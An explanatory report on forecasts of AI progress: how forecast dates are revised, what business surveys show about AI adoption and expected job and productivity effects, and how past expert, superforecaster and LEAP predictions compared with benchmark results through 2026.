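Panels have weaknesses too. People drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Members who forecast AI every month may also start to follow the news more closely than their colleagues do. LEAP can show how its members' views changed, but a fresh sample is the better way to learn whether views across the whole field also changed.

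### What a run of earlier dates shows

People often see a series of earlier dates and conclude that the next date will be earlier still. But a forecaster who makes good use of what she knows shouldn't be able to predict her own next revision in this way. Suppose Ana gives a 40% chance that AI will pass a certain test by 2028, and a trial next month will tell her more. She thinks the trial is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well she will raise her forecast to 60%, and if it goes badly she will lower it to 20%:

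0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Her present forecast should equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, because it should already include any change she can foresee. If she thinks a good trial and a bad one are equally likely, and would say 60% after the good one and 40% after the bad one, she should say 50% today.

The rule applies to the average revision, so rare, large moves in one direction can offset common, small moves in the other. Forecast dates can move this way. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 believes that HLMI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, which puts an even chance 20 years away, in 2046. Each year that passes without HLMI, she will move her date one year later. The small chance each year that HLMI arrives, which would make the date much earlier, balances these moves.

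By that standard, even the 2022 ESPAI forecast was more optimistic than it looks. If respondents had reasoned like this forecaster and learned nothing in six years, their date would have moved from 2061 to 2067, but it moved to 2060. Most people probably don't think the chance is the same every year, so the expected delay would be smaller, but a shift to an earlier date still means they found the news encouraging.

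A run of revisions toward earlier dates does not show that people had been careless, because a careful forecaster can be surprised several times in a row. ESPAI has revised its HLMI date only twice, and if each revision were equally likely to go either way, both would be earlier one time in four. Its date for the full automation of labor moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Shifts in many surveys after the release of the same model are also weak evidence that people habitually underestimate AI progress, because they all reflect one surprise.

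A long run of revisions in the same direction, across many separate questions, would be more informative. It could mean that people change their forecasts too little each time they get good news, and so have to keep revising. But a group average can lag even when every member reacts correctly. If half the respondents hear about a breakthrough this year and the other half next year, the average moves twice in the same direction, although each person revises only once. If the same people are surveyed each time, researchers can distinguish these cases by checking whether those who revised their forecasts in one round tend to revise them in the same direction in the next.

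Forecast dates have also moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and that by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. In December 2025, the project pushed back its own forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. A few months later it published another revision, and the subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", suggests that this one moved the forecast earlier.

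## What companies and workers that use AI expect

Companies know their own plans better than outside forecasters do, but business surveys rarely ask them how capable AI will become. Most ask whether a firm will use AI and how AI will affect its output and workforce, over periods of six months to three years.

### How many firms plan to use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the largest sample. The bureau sends it to 1.2 million businesses, in groups of 200,000, and receives about 20,000 replies every two weeks. The survey's two main questions about AI are whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether the respondent thinks it will use AI during the next six months (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Until November 2025, both questions covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". They now cover AI used in "any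 of its business functions", a change that almost doubled reported use, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. If all current users planned to continue, only about one in 25 non-users planned to start. Expected use was about 42% in the information sector and 17% in retail, each only two or three percentage points above current use.

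Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms already used AI and 75% expected to use it within three years.

Five-year questions are more common in surveys that technology companies pay for. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, sponsored by SAS and Microsoft. Of these executives, 76% expected AI to make credit or risk decisions on its own at scale within five years, and 10% said their banks already used it that way. Both sponsors sell AI software and benefit if banks believe their competitors are about to adopt it. The executives may have answered sincerely, but one sponsored poll is not enough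 to support a forecast that the share will rise from 10% to 76%.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

Yotzov and colleagues put the US figure at 78%. Their data come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions about 1,000 executives a month. The Census Bureau's figure from about the same time was 18%.

Allen thinks the biggest reason the results differ is how each survey weights firms. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so its result approximates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more.

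This can explain only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment, which raises the 18% only to 32% and leaves a gap of 46 points. The form of the question may explain much of that. Atlanta Fed respondents see a list of technologies, including text generation, image processing and robotics, and tick any that their firm currently uses. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget and includes some they may not think of as AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that they use AI, and that Census respondents may still assume the bureau means only substantial use.

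The share of AI users in a sample also affects forecasts. Suppose that 70% of adopters and 30% of non-adopters expect fast AI progress. If adopters are 40% of the sample, the total is:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

If adopters are 80% of the sample, the total is:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

A change in who answers can look like a change of opinion, as in repeated polls of researchers. In this example, the apparent change is 16 points. The total would be 37% if 18% of respondents were adopters, and 61% if 78% were. Organisers can reweight the answers to match the true share of adopters, but first they have to decide which survey's estimate of that share is correct.

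### What executives expect for output and jobs

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their number of employees and sales volume per employee over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. They asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, about AI's effects in 2025 and 2026.

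| Respondents | Period | Expected effect of AI on productivity | Expected effect of AI on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Next 3 years | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives only (Yotzov and colleagues) | Next 3 years | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees (Yotzov and colleagues) | Next 3 years | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| US finance executives (Baslandze and colleagues) | 2026 | +3.0% | −0.1% |

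When Baslandze and colleagues weight their answers to represent the whole economy, the expected job loss in 2026 rises to about 0.4%, or roughly 500,000 jobs. Three years at that rate would add up to 1.2%, the same as the American executives' three-year forecast in the other survey.

In the four-country survey, 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their employment and 60% expected no effect on productivity. The median expected effect was therefore zero for both, unlike the averages.

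The averages also depend on how Yotzov and colleagues turned categories into numbers. Executives chose among five options, including a fall in employment of less than 5% and a fall of more than 5%. The researchers counted the smaller fall as 2.5% and the larger as 7.5%, but "more than 5%" could mean 6% or 40%. About 8% of firms chose that option. If those firms expected to cut 15% of their jobs on average, the overall forecast would be a 1.3% fall in employment instead of 0.7%.

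The productivity figures in the two surveys are much harder to reconcile. The finance executives credited AI with a 1.8% gain in output per worker in 2025 alone, while American executives in the four-country survey reported less than 0.3% over three years. One difference is that the four-country survey defines productivity as sales per employee, which executives can look up, while "output per worker" may also make them think of faster or better work that hasn't yet produced any sales. Baslandze and colleagues found signs of this in their own data, where subtracting AI's reported effect on employment from its reported effect on revenue gives a productivity gain of only 0.6%.

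The finance executives expect the revenue to follow. Their answers about revenue and jobs in 2026 imply a productivity gain of 1.8%, the same gain they said AI had already produced in 2025. The discrepancy would be resolved if that revenue arrives, but for now the 2025 figure is their own estimate and the 2026 figure is a forecast.

Another change of wording makes one set of job forecasts look larger than it is. In March 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) asked American executives how AI would affect their "hiring levels" over the next 12 months. On average they expected a reduction of 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. These figures look close to the 1.2% loss of jobs that American executives expected over three years, but respondents who read the question literally were forecasting a much smaller change, because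 a firm hires only some of its workforce each year. If a firm with 1,000 employees usually hired 200 people a year, hiring 1% fewer would mean two fewer people, or 0.2% of its workforce.

None of these figures is a forecast for the whole labor market. Barrero and colleagues think the employment estimates are probably too pessimistic, because executives can't speak for firms that don't exist yet and higher productivity may create demand for workers elsewhere.

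The kind of work people do can also change more than the total number of jobs. The finance executives expected routine clerical jobs, such as data entry, to shrink by about 2.2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028. These jobs made up 19% of the average firm's workforce, so roughly one in nine of them would disappear if the workforce stayed the same size. The executives expected skilled technical jobs to offset more than half of the decline.

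### Users and non-users, managers and staff

Firms that invest in AI expect more from it. In the survey of finance executives, firms that had invested in 2025 or planned to in 2026 expected a productivity gain for 2026 that was 3.3 percentage points higher than other firms expected. About half of the investing firms also expected AI to take over some roles, compared with one in five of the others.

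Large and small firms expect nearly the same gain in output per worker in 2026, about 3%, but different effects on jobs. Firms with at least 500 employees expect to cut their workforce by 0.7% because of AI, while smaller firms expect theirs to grow very slightly. This difference appears only among firms that invest in AI. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that it arises because large firms have more people doing narrow tasks that AI can take over. A survey with too many large firms in its sample would therefore overstate expected job losses but give about the same estimate of productivity gains.

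Expectations also differ by sector. British information and communications firms expect the largest productivity gain over three years, 2.8%. The largest expected job losses are in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%).

American workers expect employment to rise by 0.5%, while American executives expect it to fall by 1.2%. Yotzov and colleagues emphasise a smaller gap because they compare American workers with executives across all four countries, who expect a fall of 0.7%. The comparison within America is fairer. Executives may know about plans that they haven't announced, and workers may prefer not to imagine losing their jobs. The executives' answers are also weighted towards large firms, so the two groups have different workplaces in mind. The average answer in a survey of people who use AI at work could therefore be either a rise or a fall in employment, depending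 on how many executives it includes.

### Why users expect more

Using AI may teach people what it can do. Optimists may adopt it first, or executives who have spent money on it may want to justify the expense. AI may also be more useful to some firms than to others, in which case users and non-users could both be right about their own prospects.

Among firms that invested in AI in 2025, Baslandze and colleagues found no measurable relation between the amount invested and the productivity gain reported for that year. If executives were mainly defending money they had spent, the biggest spenders should have reported the biggest gains. Most executives in the four-country survey were also willing to say that AI had made no difference, with about nine in ten reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years and a similar share reporting none on employment.

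That evidence is weaker than it looks, because many firms have spent too little on AI to need to justify it. Barrero and colleagues found that more than half of American firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Any urge to justify the spending should be strongest in that top tenth.

Firms that spend more on AI do expect larger future gains. Among firms investing in AI, tenfold higher spending over 2025 and 2026 went with an expected productivity gain for 2026 that was about half a percentage point higher. Executives with large budgets may report high expectations to justify the spending, or they may have set large budgets because they expected large gains.

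The reasons non-users give support both the idea that optimists adopt AI first and the idea that firms have different needs. Among finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% said the technology was too immature. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked non-users in its region for their reasons. Its article *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that about half said AI didn't suit their type of work, and roughly a quarter said it wasn't yet good enough to help them.

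People can think today's AI is immature and still expect it to improve quickly. About 59% of the finance executives' firms invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026, so most of the firms that had not invested planned to start within a year.

UK executives answered the same questions early in 2025 and again around the end of the year, and their answers are the best hint that people learn from using AI. The share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The job losses they expected over three years grew from 0.8% to 1.4%, and the productivity gain from 1.5% to 1.9%. But news alone might explain the change, because even executives who never used AI could read about better models during 2025.

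American executives expect AI to reduce employment, while American employees expect it to increase employment. Time spent using AI doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, since executives use it for about 1.7 hours a week and employees for about 1.8.

### Data that could separate the explanations

A single survey can't show whether a firm's optimism came before or after it adopted AI. Researchers need to question the same firms at least twice. Suppose they ask 1,000 firms, none of which uses AI yet, whether they expect fast AI progress. They ask again a year later, when some of the firms have started to use it:

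| Share expecting fast progress | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI during the year | 50% | 70% |
| Firms that did not | 40% | 45% |

The adopters were already 10 points more optimistic before they used AI at work, so neither use nor spending can explain that part of the gap. That part must come from optimists adopting first or from differences between the firms. The news may have affected both groups, which would account for a rise of about 5 points in each. The adopters' remaining 15-point rise could come from what they learned or from a wish to justify the cost.

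Firms that pay for AI may become more optimistic about it because they learn from using it or because they want to justify the spending. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a random selection of firms free access to AI, so that they gain experience without having any spending to defend. If their expectations rose as much as those of firms that paid, learning would be the better explanation. If only the paying firms became more optimistic, researchers should suspect that the spending influenced their expectations.

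Surveys would also be more useful if they asked each respondent for two forecasts, one about AI in their own firm and one about AI's performance on a fixed test. A law firm and a roofing company may reasonably give different forecasts for their own firms, but they have less reason to disagree about next year's best score on a programming test. A large gap between their forecasts of that score would suggest that they hold different beliefs about AI itself.

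Much of the necessary data may already exist, because the UK panel has questioned executives more than once and the Census Bureau sends each firm in its sample four or five surveys during a year. Analysts could identify the firms that started using AI between two surveys and compare their earlier answers with those of firms that didn't. The Census Bureau's data would show only whether plans changed, but the UK panel's would also show changes in the expected effects on jobs and productivity.

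### What firms planned and what they did

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels used the Census Bureau's six-month question to compare the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that did so six months later, for 2023 to 2026. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected. For a short period they adopted it faster, and more recently the two shares have been close.

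In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% used it in the second quarter of 2026. Finance and professional services firms still underestimated how fast they would adopt it.

The survey's figures for expected use also gave an early sign of faster growth in AI use. EIG, a US think tank, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while current use stayed on its earlier path until about the beginning of 2025.

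On average, firms' expectations were within two percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Allen's figures show that use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about two points every six months, so always predicting no change would also have been wrong by only about two points during that year. Firms did better than a no-change forecast at the end of 2025, when use was about 18% and they correctly expected an increase.

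A total can also be accurate when many firms are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 firms say they will be using AI in six months. If five of them aren't and five of the other 80 are, the predicted total is exactly right, although ten firms were wrong. Highfill and Samuels compare totals for the country and for industries, so their results don't show how well a typical firm predicts its own behaviour.

Firms have been worse at predicting what AI would do to their workforces. The New York Fed asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey about this every August. The expectations below come from Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), and the results come from the same blog's 2026 report. In both columns, the first row covers all service firms, and the other rows cover only service firms that used AI or planned to.

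| | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 44% | 61% |
| Lay off workers because of AI | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers because of AI | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hire more workers because of AI | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrain workers because of AI | Nearly 50% | Just over a third |

More firms used AI than had expected to, and fewer of them laid people off. Firms had overestimated layoffs a year earlier too, when about 13% also expected them and only 1% reported them the following August. Predictions based on such forecasts should therefore discount planned layoffs heavily, but not planned AI use.

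The forecasts cover August 2025 to February 2026, but the results cover February to August 2026. Some firms may have laid people off in the autumn and had no layoffs to report for the spring. Firms also had six more months to start using AI, so the 44% forecast may have been nearly right for February. The New York Fed could avoid this mismatch by asking about the past year as well as the past six months.

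Layoffs due to AI are also rising from a very low level, partly because more firms use AI. In 2025, 40% of service firms used AI, and 1% of those had laid people off because of it, or 0.4% of all service firms. In 2026, 61% used AI, and 4% of those had laid people off because of it, or 2.4% of all service firms, about six times the 2025 share. Firms that expected more layoffs correctly predicted the increase, but their estimates of its size were far off.

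Yotzov and colleagues argue that the executives they surveyed are good forecasters, because firms that expect higher growth in sales and employment tend to get it. But their charts show that the executives overstate the differences in growth between firms. In one set of nearly 36,000 forecasts, a firm that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another firm's grew only about 4.9 points faster on average. For employment, the figure was 4.7 points. A firm that predicts an unusually large change will therefore usually see a smaller one.

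Even if executives forecast sales perfectly, that would not prove they can forecast the effects of AI. They receive sales figures every month and can learn from their mistakes, but they get no such figure for the number of jobs that AI removed. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees expects AI to eliminate 12 jobs, and three years later it has 1,050 employees because its sales have grown. The forecast could still be right, since the company might have needed 1,062 people without AI.

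Outside data have not yet solved this problem. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Where more firms had wanted to automate work, labor's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. Productivity grew faster where more firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Baslandze and colleagues similarly found, from executives' own reports, that revenue gains were larger at firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers. Both results are correlations, and the industry data are too coarse to show what happened inside the firms that adopted AI.

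The three-year forecast periods end between November 2028 and January 2029. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so they can compare what each executive predicted with what the same person later reports. Because the later answer will also be an executive's estimate, they should survey employees at the same firms too.

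## How past forecasts compare with what happened

The researchers who answered the first ESPAI, in 2016, had to wait years to check most of their forecasts, whereas firms find out within months whether they adopted AI as planned.

### Researchers' forecasts from 2016

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at poker. For each task, he took the median number of years respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it. He used these medians to work out the forecast probability that AI could do the task about five and a half years after the survey. Then he judged which tasks AI could do.

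The experts' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random, so that poker might get the forecast for laundry, the score rose to 0.31. It also got worse when he made every date 1.5 times more distant (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about both the overall speed of progress and which areas would advance fastest.

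There is better evidence that the experts could predict the speed of progress than that they could predict the areas in which it would happen. Levermore estimates that they expected AI to manage about 9 of the 32 tasks, and he counted 10. But someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 30% chance would have scored about 0.21, as the experts did. The score of 0.31 came from shuffling the forecasts at random once, and the average over all possible shuffles of the forecasts in his table is only about 0.27. AI managed four of the eight tasks that the experts gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. Luck alone would produce a split at least that good about one time in five.

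The experts clearly put some milestones in the wrong order. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022 and AI to write simple Python code by about 2026, but AI managed the coding first. Levermore found that AI had generally advanced faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

His verdicts required several judgement calls. The survey asked when a well-funded lab could build a system for each task within a year. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore checked whether anyone had publicly shown such a system by February 2023, a year after the date of the forecasts. This probably makes his count too low, since a lab may have kept a system secret or chosen not to build one it could have built. He was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

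The score is sensitive to these verdicts. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks. Reversing that verdict would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24. If AI could really do 15 of the tasks, and experts had thought all five extra tasks unlikely, the score would be 0.34, much worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

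Levermore could score only the respondents who had named dates. The others had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first of those deadlines passed in 2026, so researchers could now compare the two groups' accuracy on the same tasks. For example, the respondents who named dates gave a median of 10 years for an even chance that AI could write a top-forty song, while the others gave only a 27.5% chance within 10 years.

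### Milestones from the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave several tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. One was fine-tuning a large language model, which means giving an existing model extra training for some purpose. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. One of the seven is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, but Epoch AI notes that the score covers only five of them.

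Another task was to build a payment-processing website from scratch. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes record results in software engineering, and Faisal reports that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Neither reports a test of this exact task. But the survey asked only whether a leading lab could build a suitable system within a year, so AI has almost certainly reached both milestones.

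AI managed two tasks two years early, but this doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. Someone who gives each of ten tasks an even chance of being achieved by 2028 should expect AI to manage about five by then, some of them well before the deadline. If AI manages all ten by 2026, the forecasts were probably too cautious. Nobody has yet checked the full list of 39 tasks in this way, and the two that Grace and colleagues highlighted both involve programming, where AI has advanced especially fast.

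The survey's clearest miss was in mathematics. Respondents gave only six tasks less than a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. One of these was solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which AI did in three years. The 2016 respondents had been even more cautious about a related task, coming up with and proving theorems worthy of top journals. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 50 years.

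### The 2022 tournament

The XPT allows a better comparison between types of forecaster, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. It ran in 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

Four of these concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It did so in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results:

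| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Forecasts were also too low in earlier contests, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that progress on the MATH benchmark was close to the fastest that either AI experts or superforecasters had thought possible. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, the experts in Steinhardt's contests underestimated progress even more than the professional forecasters did. The record therefore doesn't show that one group is always better at forecasting AI.

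The XPT's questions about climate technology went the other way. Participants expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and they expected far more machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air:

| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide removed from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

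The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about new technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only in the field that advanced quickly. The AI results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

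Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

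### Forecasters against simple rules

The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen, such as the use of certain weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change does very well on such questions, but it never predicts a turning point. It would have done very badly on the AI questions, because it would have predicted that the 2022 scores would stay the same.

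The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend-extending one. Anyone who publishes a survey's median forecast should therefore show a trend forecast beside it, since producing one takes almost no effort. If the two differ, the respondents' written reasons can help readers decide which to believe.

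### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

Forecasters who were accurate about 2024 had similar views about extinction to those who were not. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that the early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the more accurate forecasters had given much lower chances of catastrophe by 2100 than everyone else, that would have been a reason to worry less.

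One possible reason is that the skills differ. Knowing how fast test scores rise may not help anyone judge what a very capable AI would do. Another is that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Luck in the accuracy scores weakens any correlation with them:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If the true correlation between forecasting skill and long-term views were 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in short-term scores reflected skill, the observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero. The tournament results therefore rule out a strong link between short-term scores and long-term views, but a modest link between real skill and those views is still possible.

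More of the questions have a 2030 deadline, including some on American spending on computer research and on how many people in rich countries work. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey made forecasts for the end of 2025, only about a year ahead. They chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years of it. Epoch AI published the results:

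| | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

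(The first, second and fifth starting values include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents had not yet seen.)

The median forecast was close for most of the benchmarks, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Respondents also underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. A forecast of no change would still have been less accurate on every question except the one about public concern.

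The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the result before o3's announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the errors roughly cancelled out. The starting value was also too high for a fair comparison, because it came from OpenAI's own test of o3. The final result was based on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored only about 19%.

Some of the other results are uncertain too. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a score from December isn't quite comparable with the starting value. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13.

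Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

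### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The outdated starting value for revenue explains about two fifths of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times that value. The same multiple of the correct starting value, about $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the total for the year. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly used the annualised figure, two used the full-year total, and 22 were too vague to classify. Misreading probably explains little of the error, because anyone who multiplied the starting value by a growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading.

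Most of the error was in the growth rate, because revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year rather than the predicted 3.4-fold. Even this group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, underestimated how much customers would pay for AI in 2025.

### Whether early dates went with better forecasts

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later, although progress that year was fast. Epoch AI found an average score of −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and one at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

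Neither group was more accurate overall because people who expected HLMI early tended to give higher forecasts, which helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the result was almost exactly the median forecast, so forecasting too high hurt accuracy as much as forecasting too low. One year's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about who is right about HLMI, and the comparison left out revenue, the question with the most surprising result.

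Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges would contain the result. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over all seven questions was 77%, so people who gave ranges were only slightly overconfident. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

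### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's first surveys date from the second half of 2025, and AI has already passed several of the levels that the median expert expected years later:

| | Median expert's forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 87% on a corrected version |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 87% on a corrected version |
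| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030 | 20% | AI had helped solve two |

The first forecast for FrontierMath was reasonable. According to Murphy and colleagues, the typical expert's 25th to 75th percentile range for the end of 2025 was 23% to 41%, which just includes the result. But AI Digest's respondents came much closer, with forecasts made about half a year earlier.

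The later forecasts were far too low. The typical expert in LEAP's survey gave only a one-in-four chance of a score above 70% on three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2027. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers, according to Epoch AI results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

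These scores may not settle LEAP's question, because they come from a second version of the benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, says Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after which all models scored higher. The old version had apparently marked some correct answers as wrong. In such cases, LEAP's rules call for a test on the original problems.

That rule keeps the scores comparable, but it could produce a misleading result. Suppose the original three tiers had 300 problems and the answer key was wrong for 90 of them. A perfect model would then score 70%, and the median forecast of 75% for 2030 would look slightly too optimistic. The organisers should publish the score on both versions.

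The comparison for LiveCodeBench Pro has a different weakness, which is that it rests on very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and four earlier models had solved three between them. The median forecast for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems, so GPT-5.2 beat it by only three. The experts still underestimated the model, but the difference of 19 percentage points makes their error look larger than it was.

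### The Millennium Prize Problems

The median expert on LEAP gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, little more than a year after the forecast, that its agents had solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute subject expertise.

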